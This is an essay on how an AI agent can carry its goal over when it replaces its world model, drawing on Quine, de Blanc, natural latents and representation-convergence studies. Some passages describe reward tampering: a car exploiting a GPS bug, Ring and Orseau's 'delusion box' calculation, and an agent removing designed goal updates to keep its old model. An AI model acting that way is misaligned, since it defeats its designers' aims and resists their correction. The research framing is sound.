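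Thompson and colleagues took their translations from dictionaries and then measured how well each pair matched, so their scores cannot show that a linguist without a dictionary would arrive at the same pairs. Such a linguist might look for the pairing that gives the highest scores. This could work well for number words. With family words, he would risk swapping the sexes throughout, pairing the word for "mother" with "father", "daughter" with "son" and "she" with "he", because much of the pattern would stay the same. Seeing a mother with her baby would correct the mistake.

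No scene will help decide between two linguists' translations of the native word "lom", "came into the world before" and "ranks above". The pattern among words might favor the first translation if "lom" appears near the words that people everywhere use to talk about age. Quine's linguist can use this evidence, since it comes from what the natives can be observed to say. The second linguist can answer that he has translated those neighboring words differently too. If his translations still fit the pattern worse after every adjustment, most linguists would call him wrong, while Quine would say that the first linguist had found the simpler manual.

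## What does matching predictions between two world models fix?

Quine's two linguists can disagree for years about how to translate "lom" without any native noticing. The choice of translation can matter more for an artificial agent, because its programmers may have stated its goal in terms of a world model that the agent is about to replace, and the agent then has to translate the goal into the new model.

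A world model is an agent's representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what it will observe. Most world models contain hidden states, which the agent never observes directly but uses to explain its observations. The agent's goal is often a utility function, which gives each state of the model a number, higher for better states. De Blanc imagines an agent whose world model is based on classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its model may no longer contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the utility function then gives numbers to states that the agent has stopped using.

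The agent needs a bridge, a map that pairs the states of one model with those of the other, even when the models differ only in the order of their states. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model with two hidden states that represents 90 percent confidence in one of them as (0.9, 0.1). Another model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's reward depends on the first number, switching models makes it pursue the opposite goal, although nothing in its surroundings has changed.

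The agent has one advantage over Quine's linguist because the same sensors supply both of its models, so it doesn't need to establish that two people can share a stimulation. It resembles the bilingual who pairs "Soltero" with "Bachelor" by noticing that he would accept them on the same occasions. De Blanc assumes that the sensors and motors stay the same, and leaves open what the agent should do if somebody replaces them.

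### Building the bridge

De Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the matrix Tˣ for that action gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The agent then gets a sensor reading, and a single matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

The bridge is a matrix φ with one column for each new state, listing the probabilities with which that state counts as each old state. To carry its goal over, the agent gives each new state the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The new utility function is U∘φ, where U is the old one.

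The bridge has to come from the structure of the two models, since the names of the states are as little help as the sound of "gavagai". If the models have the same structure, φ should pair corresponding states exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second matrix, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones, though it need not exactly undo φ. He then measures how well each model can stand in for the other:

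- **Transitions.** Start from a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction.
- **Sensor readings.** The readings that the old model predicts for a translated state should be close to those the new model predicts for the original, and the reverse.

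The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. For a column with true probabilities t and approximate probabilities a, it is Σ t log(t/a). It is zero when the two agree, and infinite when the approximation gives no chance at all to something that can happen. (The formula de Blanc printed has an extra map in each sensor term, which leaves matrices of the wrong size to compare. The version above follows his description in words.)

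Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar when each can simulate the other, and *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the idea to work on concurrent processes around 1980. In machine learning, bisimulation now usually requires matching rewards as well. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if they yield the same rewards and lead, under any action, to bisimilar states. De Blanc could not require matching rewards, because the new states have no values until the bridge supplies them.

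### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent's old model has four cells in a row. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then finds that the corridor has five cells. It could discover this by walking from the left end and reaching the right end after four steps instead of three.

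His program started from random numbers and adjusted them little by little to lower the total. It found several solutions that small changes could not improve, and he reported the best from ten runs.

| New cell | Steps to the left end | Steps to the right end | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | old cell 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | old cell 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | old cell 2 (0.503) or old cell 3 (0.496) |
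| 4 | 3 | 1 | old cell 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | old cell 4 |

The two ends map with certainty because the agent can see them. Suppose φ mapped the new right end to the old right end with probability 0.9, and to an inner cell otherwise. The old model would then predict the reading "right end" 90 percent of the time in a place where the agent always gets it. This would add −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the total, and any other probability below 1 would also add to it.

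The three inner cells of the new corridor all give the reading "neither", so the sensor terms are the same however φ divides them between the two old inner cells. The agent can tell these cells apart only by walking. Old cell 2 was one step from the left end and two from the right, and old cell 3 was the reverse. The new middle cell is two steps from both ends, so it matches old cell 2 in its distance from the right end and old cell 3 in its distance from the left. Although the criterion compares single steps rather than whole walks, it also splits the middle cell almost evenly between the two. The corridor is symmetric, so the small departure from one half probably comes from the search.

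The fit is rough, because a corridor of four cells cannot behave like one of five. Suppose the agent stands in the new middle cell and uses the old model to predict a step to the right. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so the step takes it to cell 3 or 4. Translated back through φ⁻¹, this prediction gives a probability of 0.50 for new cell 5, 0.36 for new cell 4, and 0.14 for staying in the middle, although the step will actually take the agent to new cell 4.

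The goals still carry over fairly well. The goal of standing at the right end, (0, 0, 0, 1) in the old model, becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). De Blanc thought this was natural, though he allowed that someone might argue for stopping one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The goal of standing in the second cell, (0, 1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent will go to the new second cell if it can, and otherwise to the middle cell, which has about half the value.

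Whether the programmer wanted this depends on why he chose the second cell. If he wanted the agent one step inside the left-hand door, the new second cell is right. If he wanted it beside a power socket two steps from the right-hand end, the agent should stand in the middle. Both descriptions fitted the same cell of the old model, so he had no reason to say which he meant. The agent cannot find out from the numbers he wrote down, by comparing models or by walking up and down, but it could ask him.

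### A difference that no observation reveals

Sometimes walking doesn't help the agent. Suppose the old model includes a vault under the floor, containing a lamp that is either lit or unlit. Nobody can open the vault, no light or heat escapes from it, and the lamp never changes. The programmer gave the lit state a value of 1 and the unlit state 0. The agent then adopts a simpler model that has a single state for the vault and predicts every observation just as well.

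The bridge counts the new state as "lit" with probability p and as "unlit" with probability 1 − p. The two old states give the same readings, so the sensor terms are zero for every p. The value of the new state is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The agent's observations are therefore consistent with the vault having any value from 0 to 1.

The full criterion does pick a number, because it also measures how well the new model reproduces the old transitions. In the old model a lit lamp stays lit. After a translation into the new model and back, it is lit only with probability p, which adds −log p to the total. An unlit lamp likewise adds −log(1 − p). For each action, the sum is

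−log p − log(1 − p)

The formula gives 2.41 when p is 0.9 and reaches its lowest value, 1.39, when p is one half. The minimum falls at one half because the formula treats the two old states alike, not because any observation favors that value. If the programmer had listed two unlit states, "switched off" and "broken", the same calculation would have given the vault a value of one third.

The number matters when the agent has another option. If it can either guard the vault or do another job worth 0.4, it will guard the vault when the programmer listed one unlit state and do the other job when he listed two.

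A model that predicts observations correctly can still lead an agent to act badly. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, describe an agent in a corridor of five cells that picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other. It never observes whether it is carrying the load. It gets a reward of 1 for loading when empty and 1 for unloading when loaded, so its best policy is to walk back and forth. They convert a model of this task into one that contains only predictions of future observations. Carrying the load doesn't affect those observations, so the conversion merges the loaded and unloaded states in each cell. The closest reward function that the new model allows gives 0.5 at either end, loaded or not. Under that function, the agent's best policy is to walk to one end and stay there.

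In 100-step simulations, an agent that planned with the merged rewards scored 0.6 on the real task. An agent that planned with the original model scored 4.5, and one that moved at random scored 1.2. Baisero and Amato used a least-squares approximation instead of de Blanc's criterion and got the same even split. They examined 63 test problems, most of them standard, and in 8 of these, predictions of observations could not reproduce the rewards.

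The load differs from the lamp because an agent that remembers where it has been can work out whether it is loaded, though no reading will ever confirm it. The new model merges the loaded and unloaded states, so it loses information that the agent had and could act on.

Baisero and Amato fix the model by making it predict rewards as well as observations, which separates "loaded" from "unloaded" and restores the right behavior. The stricter definition of bisimulation would have the same effect. An agent could protect its goal whenever it changes models by never merging states with different values. But it would then keep the lamp in its model forever, even if it had no reason to think there was a lamp. This policy makes sense for the load, which a bystander can see, but it seems odd for the lamp.

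### Visible, testable and untestable differences

These examples involve three kinds of difference between hidden states. A difference is visible if the two states give different readings now. It is testable if they give the same reading now but some series of actions would lead to different readings later. It is untestable if the two states would give the same readings now and after any series of actions.

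Visible differences correspond to Quine's observation sentences. The agent can pair the right end of one corridor with the right end of the other by looking, without knowing how many cells are in between, much as the linguist can start with "Gavagai".

The closest match for testable differences is a sentence like "Bachelor", which becomes more observational under a longer modulus. Similarly, an agent can tell the inner cells apart by treating its last few moves and readings as one long observation, provided it has recently been at an end. The agent has its own record of those moves and readings, whereas Quine's linguist cannot at first see what a native has stored.

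*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) represents the state of a system entirely as predictions about the outcomes of tests on it. In such a model, the second cell of the old corridor is just the place where one step left leads to the left end and two steps right lead to the right end. This resembles Quine's use of observation categoricals to say what a theory implies for experience. But the corridor also shows that tests need not lead to a single translation, because the new middle cell passes the second test and fails the first.

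Untestable differences correspond to the sentences on which Quine's rival manuals differ. A bridge with p at 0.9 and a bridge with p at 0.1 match on every observation but differ on whether the vault is worth guarding. Whether a difference is untestable depends on the observer, just as whether a sentence is observational depends on the community. For example, a camera mounted on the agent's back would make the load visible.

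The vault is still an imperfect match for Quine's thesis, because the new model has no lamp, whereas Quine's linguists both have a full set of English sentences to choose from. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard kind of model with hidden states, actions and observations. The paper constructs two POMDPs with the same number of hidden states that give the same probabilities for every series of observations, whatever the agent does, but differ internally.

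Each model has a left end, which the agent can recognize, and two other places, which always give the same readings as each other. Call them "near" and "far". One action sends the agent back to the left end, another lets it check whether it is there, and a third, called "float", moves it at random. Their matrices give these probabilities for a float:

| Move | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| left end to left end | 0.400 | 0.400 |
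| left end to near | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| left end to far | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| near to left end | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| near to near | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| near to far | 0.400 | 0.399 |
| far to left end | 0 | 0 |
| far to near | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| far to far | 0.500 | 0.474 |

An agent that starts at the left end and floats twice can return there by way of the near place. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.5 in model A and 0.526 × 0.475 in model B, and both come to 0.25. The probabilities also match for longer series of actions, so no amount of floating and checking could show which model is correct.

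Suppose an agent learns its model from observations and someone then gives it the goal of being in the near place. After one float from the left end, the probability that the agent has reached its goal is 0.5 if it learned model A and 0.526 if it learned model B.

An agent with a goal in model A can carry it over to model B without loss. The bridge maps B's near place to A's near place with probability 0.95 and to A's far place with probability 0.05, so B's near place gets a value of 0.95, and 0.526 × 0.95 is 0.5 again. No exact bridge exists in the other direction, because it would have to map A's near place to B's near place with probability 1.053 and to B's far place with probability −0.053, and probabilities cannot be negative. So even when two models make all the same predictions, an exact bridge may exist in only one direction.

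### Could the goal be about observations instead?

Shaw and colleagues note that the ambiguity does no harm to an agent whose goal is a function of its observations. The observations stay the same when the model changes, as long as the agent keeps its sensors. If the corridor agent's goal were to get the reading "right end", it would need no bridge. A programmer could even state the load task this way, since alternately loading and unloading amounts to alternately seeing the two ends of the corridor. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, which is to maximize the values that arrive in a reward channel.

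De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes in the world. Any signal it receives is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

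Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. If each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, the agent can use the box to give itself 1 every time. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it.

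- Using the box is worth at least P.
- Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P).

Using the box is therefore better when P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. An agent whose goal is a particular series of observations will also use the box if that produces the series sooner. Of the four kinds of agent Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent had good reason to leave the box alone, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

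Goals about observations can also go wrong without any tampering. Shaw and colleagues wanted an agent to go to the middle of a hallway, where its readings were ambiguous, as a robot might do to collect data for a poor sensor. When they rewarded the readings typical of the middle, the agent kept taking an unnecessary reset action. An agent that could be anywhere in the hallway gets, on average, the same mixture of readings as one in the middle, so it earned as much reward by losing track of its position as by reaching the middle. When they rewarded the hidden middle state itself, the agent behaved as intended once it had enough data to learn how its actions moved it.

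People's goals are often about things they do not observe. *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to learn what a man wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. Unless the AI points this out, he will probably rank that world equal to an otherwise similar one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second.

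*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from that model. Hibbard drew the idea from human motives. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were rather than what he could see of them. An agent designed this way would avoid the delusion box, which lets an agent fake its own observations, because faking them would spoil the information it needs to pursue its goal.

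In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. If it overwrites its readings, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. This argument depends on the random changes. As Hibbard acknowledged, in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the model could stop looking without lowering its score.

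An agent whose goal is defined on its world model can act badly if the model is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. The programmer also has to define the goal before the agent learns its model, so he cannot assign numbers to the model's states. Hibbard instead has him write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent matches to something in the model it learns.

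This improves on transferring numbers across a bridge. In the corridor, the programmer would have had to write either "one step from the left end" or "two steps from the right end", so the longer corridor would have caused no confusion. But a description may fit several things in the new model or none. For example, "The lamp in the vault is lit" fits nothing in the model that has no lamp. Hibbard wrote that when nothing fits, the agent may fail or keep looking for a match.

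The agent might also resist the change. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argued that an agent should recompute its utility function as its model improves, because errors in the model cause errors in the goal. The agent's designers build in these updates, but the agent may calculate that removing them would better serve its present goal. An agent that values the lit lamp at 1, and foresees a model in which the vault is worth one half, has a reason to keep its old model.

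Everitt and colleagues point out a further limit on goals defined by an agent's beliefs. If the agent learns its model only to predict future observations, the model need not represent anything that those observations could not reveal. Such a model would leave out both the load and the lamp. A goal about hidden things can carry over to a new model only if that model contains something that plays the same role as the old hidden state. Wentworth and Lorell have looked for conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must both contain something that plays that role.

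## When do hidden concepts translate as well?

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same surroundings. The two models give every observation the same probability, but Alice's hidden variables may be nothing like Bob's. Alice wants to choose hers so that Bob's will determine them, whatever his turn out to be. Anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could then work out the values of Alice's, and a goal defined on her variables would carry over to his model.

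### Mediation and redundancy

Divide what both agents observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the two halves of a scene, or the morning's readings and the afternoon's. Call Alice's hidden variable, or latent, Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given the value of Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
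- **Redundancy.** Each part alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any sizable chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the molecules in a distant one.

In a simpler example that can be treated exactly, a factory dyes both gloves of a pair red or both green, and each glove then picks up its own scratches. X₁ is the left glove and X₂ the right. Alice's latent is the color of the pair. Anyone can read it off either glove, and it mediates between them because, given the color, the scratches on one glove reveal nothing about the other. Bob's model has forty dye batches, some red and some green, and his latent is the batch number. It also mediates, but it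 fails redundancy because nobody can tell from a glove which red batch it came from. The two models predict the same gloves, yet Bob's batch number determines Alice's color but not vice versa.

### The theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

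The glove example shows why redundancy is enough. Suppose some value of Bob's latent allowed both red and green gloves. Because his latent mediates, the two gloves are independent given that value, so a red left glove would sometimes come with a green right one. This never happens, so every value of Bob's latent must determine the color.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use any latent that mediates, and X₁ itself mediates, since someone who knows every detail of the left glove can learn nothing more about it from the right one. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, X₁ must determine it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. For example, if Alice had chosen the batch number and Bob had used the left glove, she could not have recovered the batch number from it.

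The "only if" half of the theorem depends on letting Bob's hidden variable be something he can observe, which may seem unfair. If Alice knew more about Bob, such as that he prefers compact models, she might be able to rely on more of her concepts carrying over.

### Two thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare outside invented examples, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. They measure redundancy by how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after seeing only one part, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If one latent mediates with an error of ε₁, and each part alone determines another latent with an error of at most ε₂, then the first latent determines the second to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

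In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches without error. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first majority.

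A rough calculation is consistent with this. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves serious doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That interval covers 0.06 of the whole range, and the doubt within it is about one bit.

Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits if the chance of a heads majority follows the usual bell-curve approximation.

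The majority is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. Even when two batches both have more heads than tails, their numbers of heads are likely to be similar, and the bias explains this while the majority doesn't. The bias comes much closer to meeting both conditions if the parts are large enough. One flip gives almost no evidence about the bias but 500 flips give a good deal, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into two large ones. A linguist gains in much the same way by lengthening the modulus until "Bachelor" becomes more observational.

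### How far does the guarantee reach?

In the exact case, Alice can be sure of translating only what can be read off each observed part. This is close to Quine's distinction between observation sentences and other sentences. An observation sentence could report the color of the gloves but not their batch number.

Redundancy is a slightly different requirement from Quine's, because it requires agreement even among people who each saw a different part of an occasion, while Quine asked for agreement only among people who witness the same occasion. For example, a scratch on the left glove is in plain view, but Bob's latent may leave it out. This does no harm, since he and Alice can both look at the glove.

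The theorem also covers some words that Quine would have called theoretical, such as "temperature" in the goal of de Blanc's agent. If the agent's new model explains why measurements in different parts of the region agree, it must determine the temperature, whether or not the model includes atoms. The agent still has to find out which feature of the new model corresponds to temperature, and Wentworth and Lorell leave that to the agents.

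The guarantee fails if Bob has no explanation of why the gloves match. His whole theory might be the observation categorical "Whenever the left glove is red, the right glove is red". Then he has no hidden variables to mediate, and Alice's "color of the pair" corresponds only to what he sees.

The lamp in the vault fails the redundancy condition because no observation reveals it. The load in the corridor also fails the condition, because the agent's past moves reveal the load but the agent's later readings do not.

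Many human concerns are vulnerable in this way. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables in their own models of the world, and only a little on their sense data. A man may hope that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although he will never find out. He may care whether a stranger's smile is genuine, or even whether ghosts are happy. An AI system that tries to help him can use his model of the world, which may predict badly, or its own, in which the things he cares about may have no counterpart. Watching his choices will not always help, because they give no evidence of how much he values the happiness of people they never affect.

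These cases differ partly in how much redundant evidence there is for each. Wentworth thought that even an alien would notice the pattern behind the word "tree", since examining one tree yields information about others. A stranger's happiness shows in his voice, in what he does the next day and in what his friends report, so a model that explained all of these together would probably need something like the concept of happiness. Ghosts leave no traces. The missing person's happiness leaves traces like the stranger's, but the man won't see them, so he and the AI system share no observations to which the theorem could apply.

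### A network that predicts orbits

Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners, whereas Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied what an actual neural network learns from prediction. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with a fit above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

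They then gave the network a small sample of the true gravitational forces and trained it to supply the rest. A network that had learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one's forces were badly wrong. A program that searched for formulas to fit the network's answers found a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five laws left out distance. When the program was given the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

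The test was a little harsh. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a network that sees only positions learns little about mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit. This does not explain why distance dropped out, though.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so that at the start of training the symbols for neighboring places had nothing in common. Liu and colleagues supplied plain numbers instead, and varied how many past positions a network could use. They then checked how accurately a simple linear formula could recover two things from the network's internal activity, the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit. The scores are fits on the same scale:

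| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks trained on the same kind of orbits. The one with the short memory came to rely on something like Newton's forces, and the one with the long memory on something like Kepler's ellipses. The long-memory network predicted the orbits better.

These networks are a small model of Quine's rival theories, but we can translate between them. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the force on a planet of a given mass depends only on where the planet is, so the Keplerian network had all the information it needed to compute the force. This shows a weakness in the guarantee that Alice's latent will be a function of Bob's, since the function may be too complicated for anyone to find, or Bob's model may never use it. Liu and colleagues also suspect that a Keplerian network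 would fail in situations unlike its training, while a Newtonian one would not. If so, further observations could distinguish the two, so they are not perfect rivals in Quine's sense.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white tiles. Their networks read the moves of a game and predicted a legal next move about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got tiles wrong, but the mistaken board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. Two such boards can lead to different games, so the difference can be tested later in the game, even though it doesn't affect which moves are legal next.

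### Do different networks settle on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell were optimistic that concepts converge in practice. They pointed out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. For the second claim they cited the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in more similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

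Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network placed nearest. They did the same for its caption with a language network, then counted how many of the ten matched. Thompson and colleagues used a similar method to compare words across languages, and it raises a similar question about how much a score means.

Networks can score high on similarity without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using another common measure of similarity. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. The trained models were also much more alike in the layers that take in a problem (0.875) than in the later layers that produce the answer (0.274).

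Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance by pairing pictures with the wrong captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After this correction, similarity in the overall arrangement of the items no longer rose clearly with a language model's ability. On one standard measure, its correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the whole arrangement.

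In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) thought this conflated the distinction between near and far with the distinction between which items go together and how far apart they are. For each network, they joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then checked whether the links were the same in two networks. Agreement on the links also remained after the correction and generally grew with the networks' ability, while agreement on exact distances was much weaker at both scales.

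Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, made the test harder by adding pictures, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbor in the vision network is a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language network it is a caption that names the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

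This is roughly what we would expect from redundancy. Here the picture is X₁ and the caption is X₂. Both show that there is a car, but usually only the picture shows the angle. The theorem does not strictly apply, because the two networks predict different things, but what they share seems to be what both the picture and the caption show.

The test closest to de Blanc's problem compares world models directly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen in five simulated tasks, including a maze and a room divided by a wall. Each predictor received the scene through a different ready-made vision network. During training, the predictors that used transformer-based vision networks mostly grew more alike, but one that used ResNet, an older design, did not. That predictor also planned poorly, succeeding 30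 percent of the time in the walled room against 92 percent for the best, so its result is weak evidence about models that predict equally well.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through a small network, training only the connecting parts. One combination succeeded 90 percent of the time in the maze and 62 percent in the walled room, where the two original predictors had succeeded 90 and 86 percent of the time. Two combinations that began with layers from a weaker predictor almost never succeeded in the walled room. Information that matters for planning can therefore pass between some models through a fairly simple translation. But success at planning cannot show whether the translation preserves distinctions that never affect the plan, such as whether a lamp is lit.

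### Where the comparison with language breaks down

The receptor problem arises between a person and an AI system because they may observe the same rabbit through very different sensors. It does not arise between two models, because researchers can give both exactly the same recording and test their agreement on as many recordings as they like.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Quine and Davidson, who relied on behavior, with David Lewis, who in 1974 let an interpreter use every physical fact about a person. Lewis did not consider this practical, since nobody has all those facts. But researchers can have nearly all the equivalent facts about an artificial neural network, and they can change its internal activity to see what happens.

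Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from an Othello network's activity whether a black tile stood on a given square. When they altered the activity to match a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This seems to conflict with what Vafa and colleagues found, but a network might use the board to choose its moves without using it as a basis for learning new tasks.

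A network can also contain information that has little effect on its answers. Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one language model's activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activity the classifier relied on changed between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of the models' answers.

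To get from internal activity to meaning, an interpreter needs a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses the state, or to both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition and democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. So even when an interpreter can see the whole mechanism, interpretation is easiest for concepts close to observation, as Quine would have expected.

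Inspecting a model's internals settles some questions that behavior leaves open. For example, it can distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one before anyone has found an orbit that they predict differently. But it does not settle every question about translation. We know every internal probability in the two models with a "near" place and a "far" place, yet an exact bridge between them exists in only one direction.

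An agent cannot always tell by inspection which bridge to choose for its goal, but it can sometimes ask. If the programmer who valued the second cell of the corridor had a power socket in mind, he can say so, and the agent discovers what he meant.

But he may never have thought about a longer corridor. When the agent asks, he has to decide what he wants from now on, because his old goal does not cover this case. The man who cares about ghosts is in the same position when he learns there are none. He might stop caring, or he might look after graves for the sake of the living. An agent that compared his old model with its own and took the closest match would make that choice for him.
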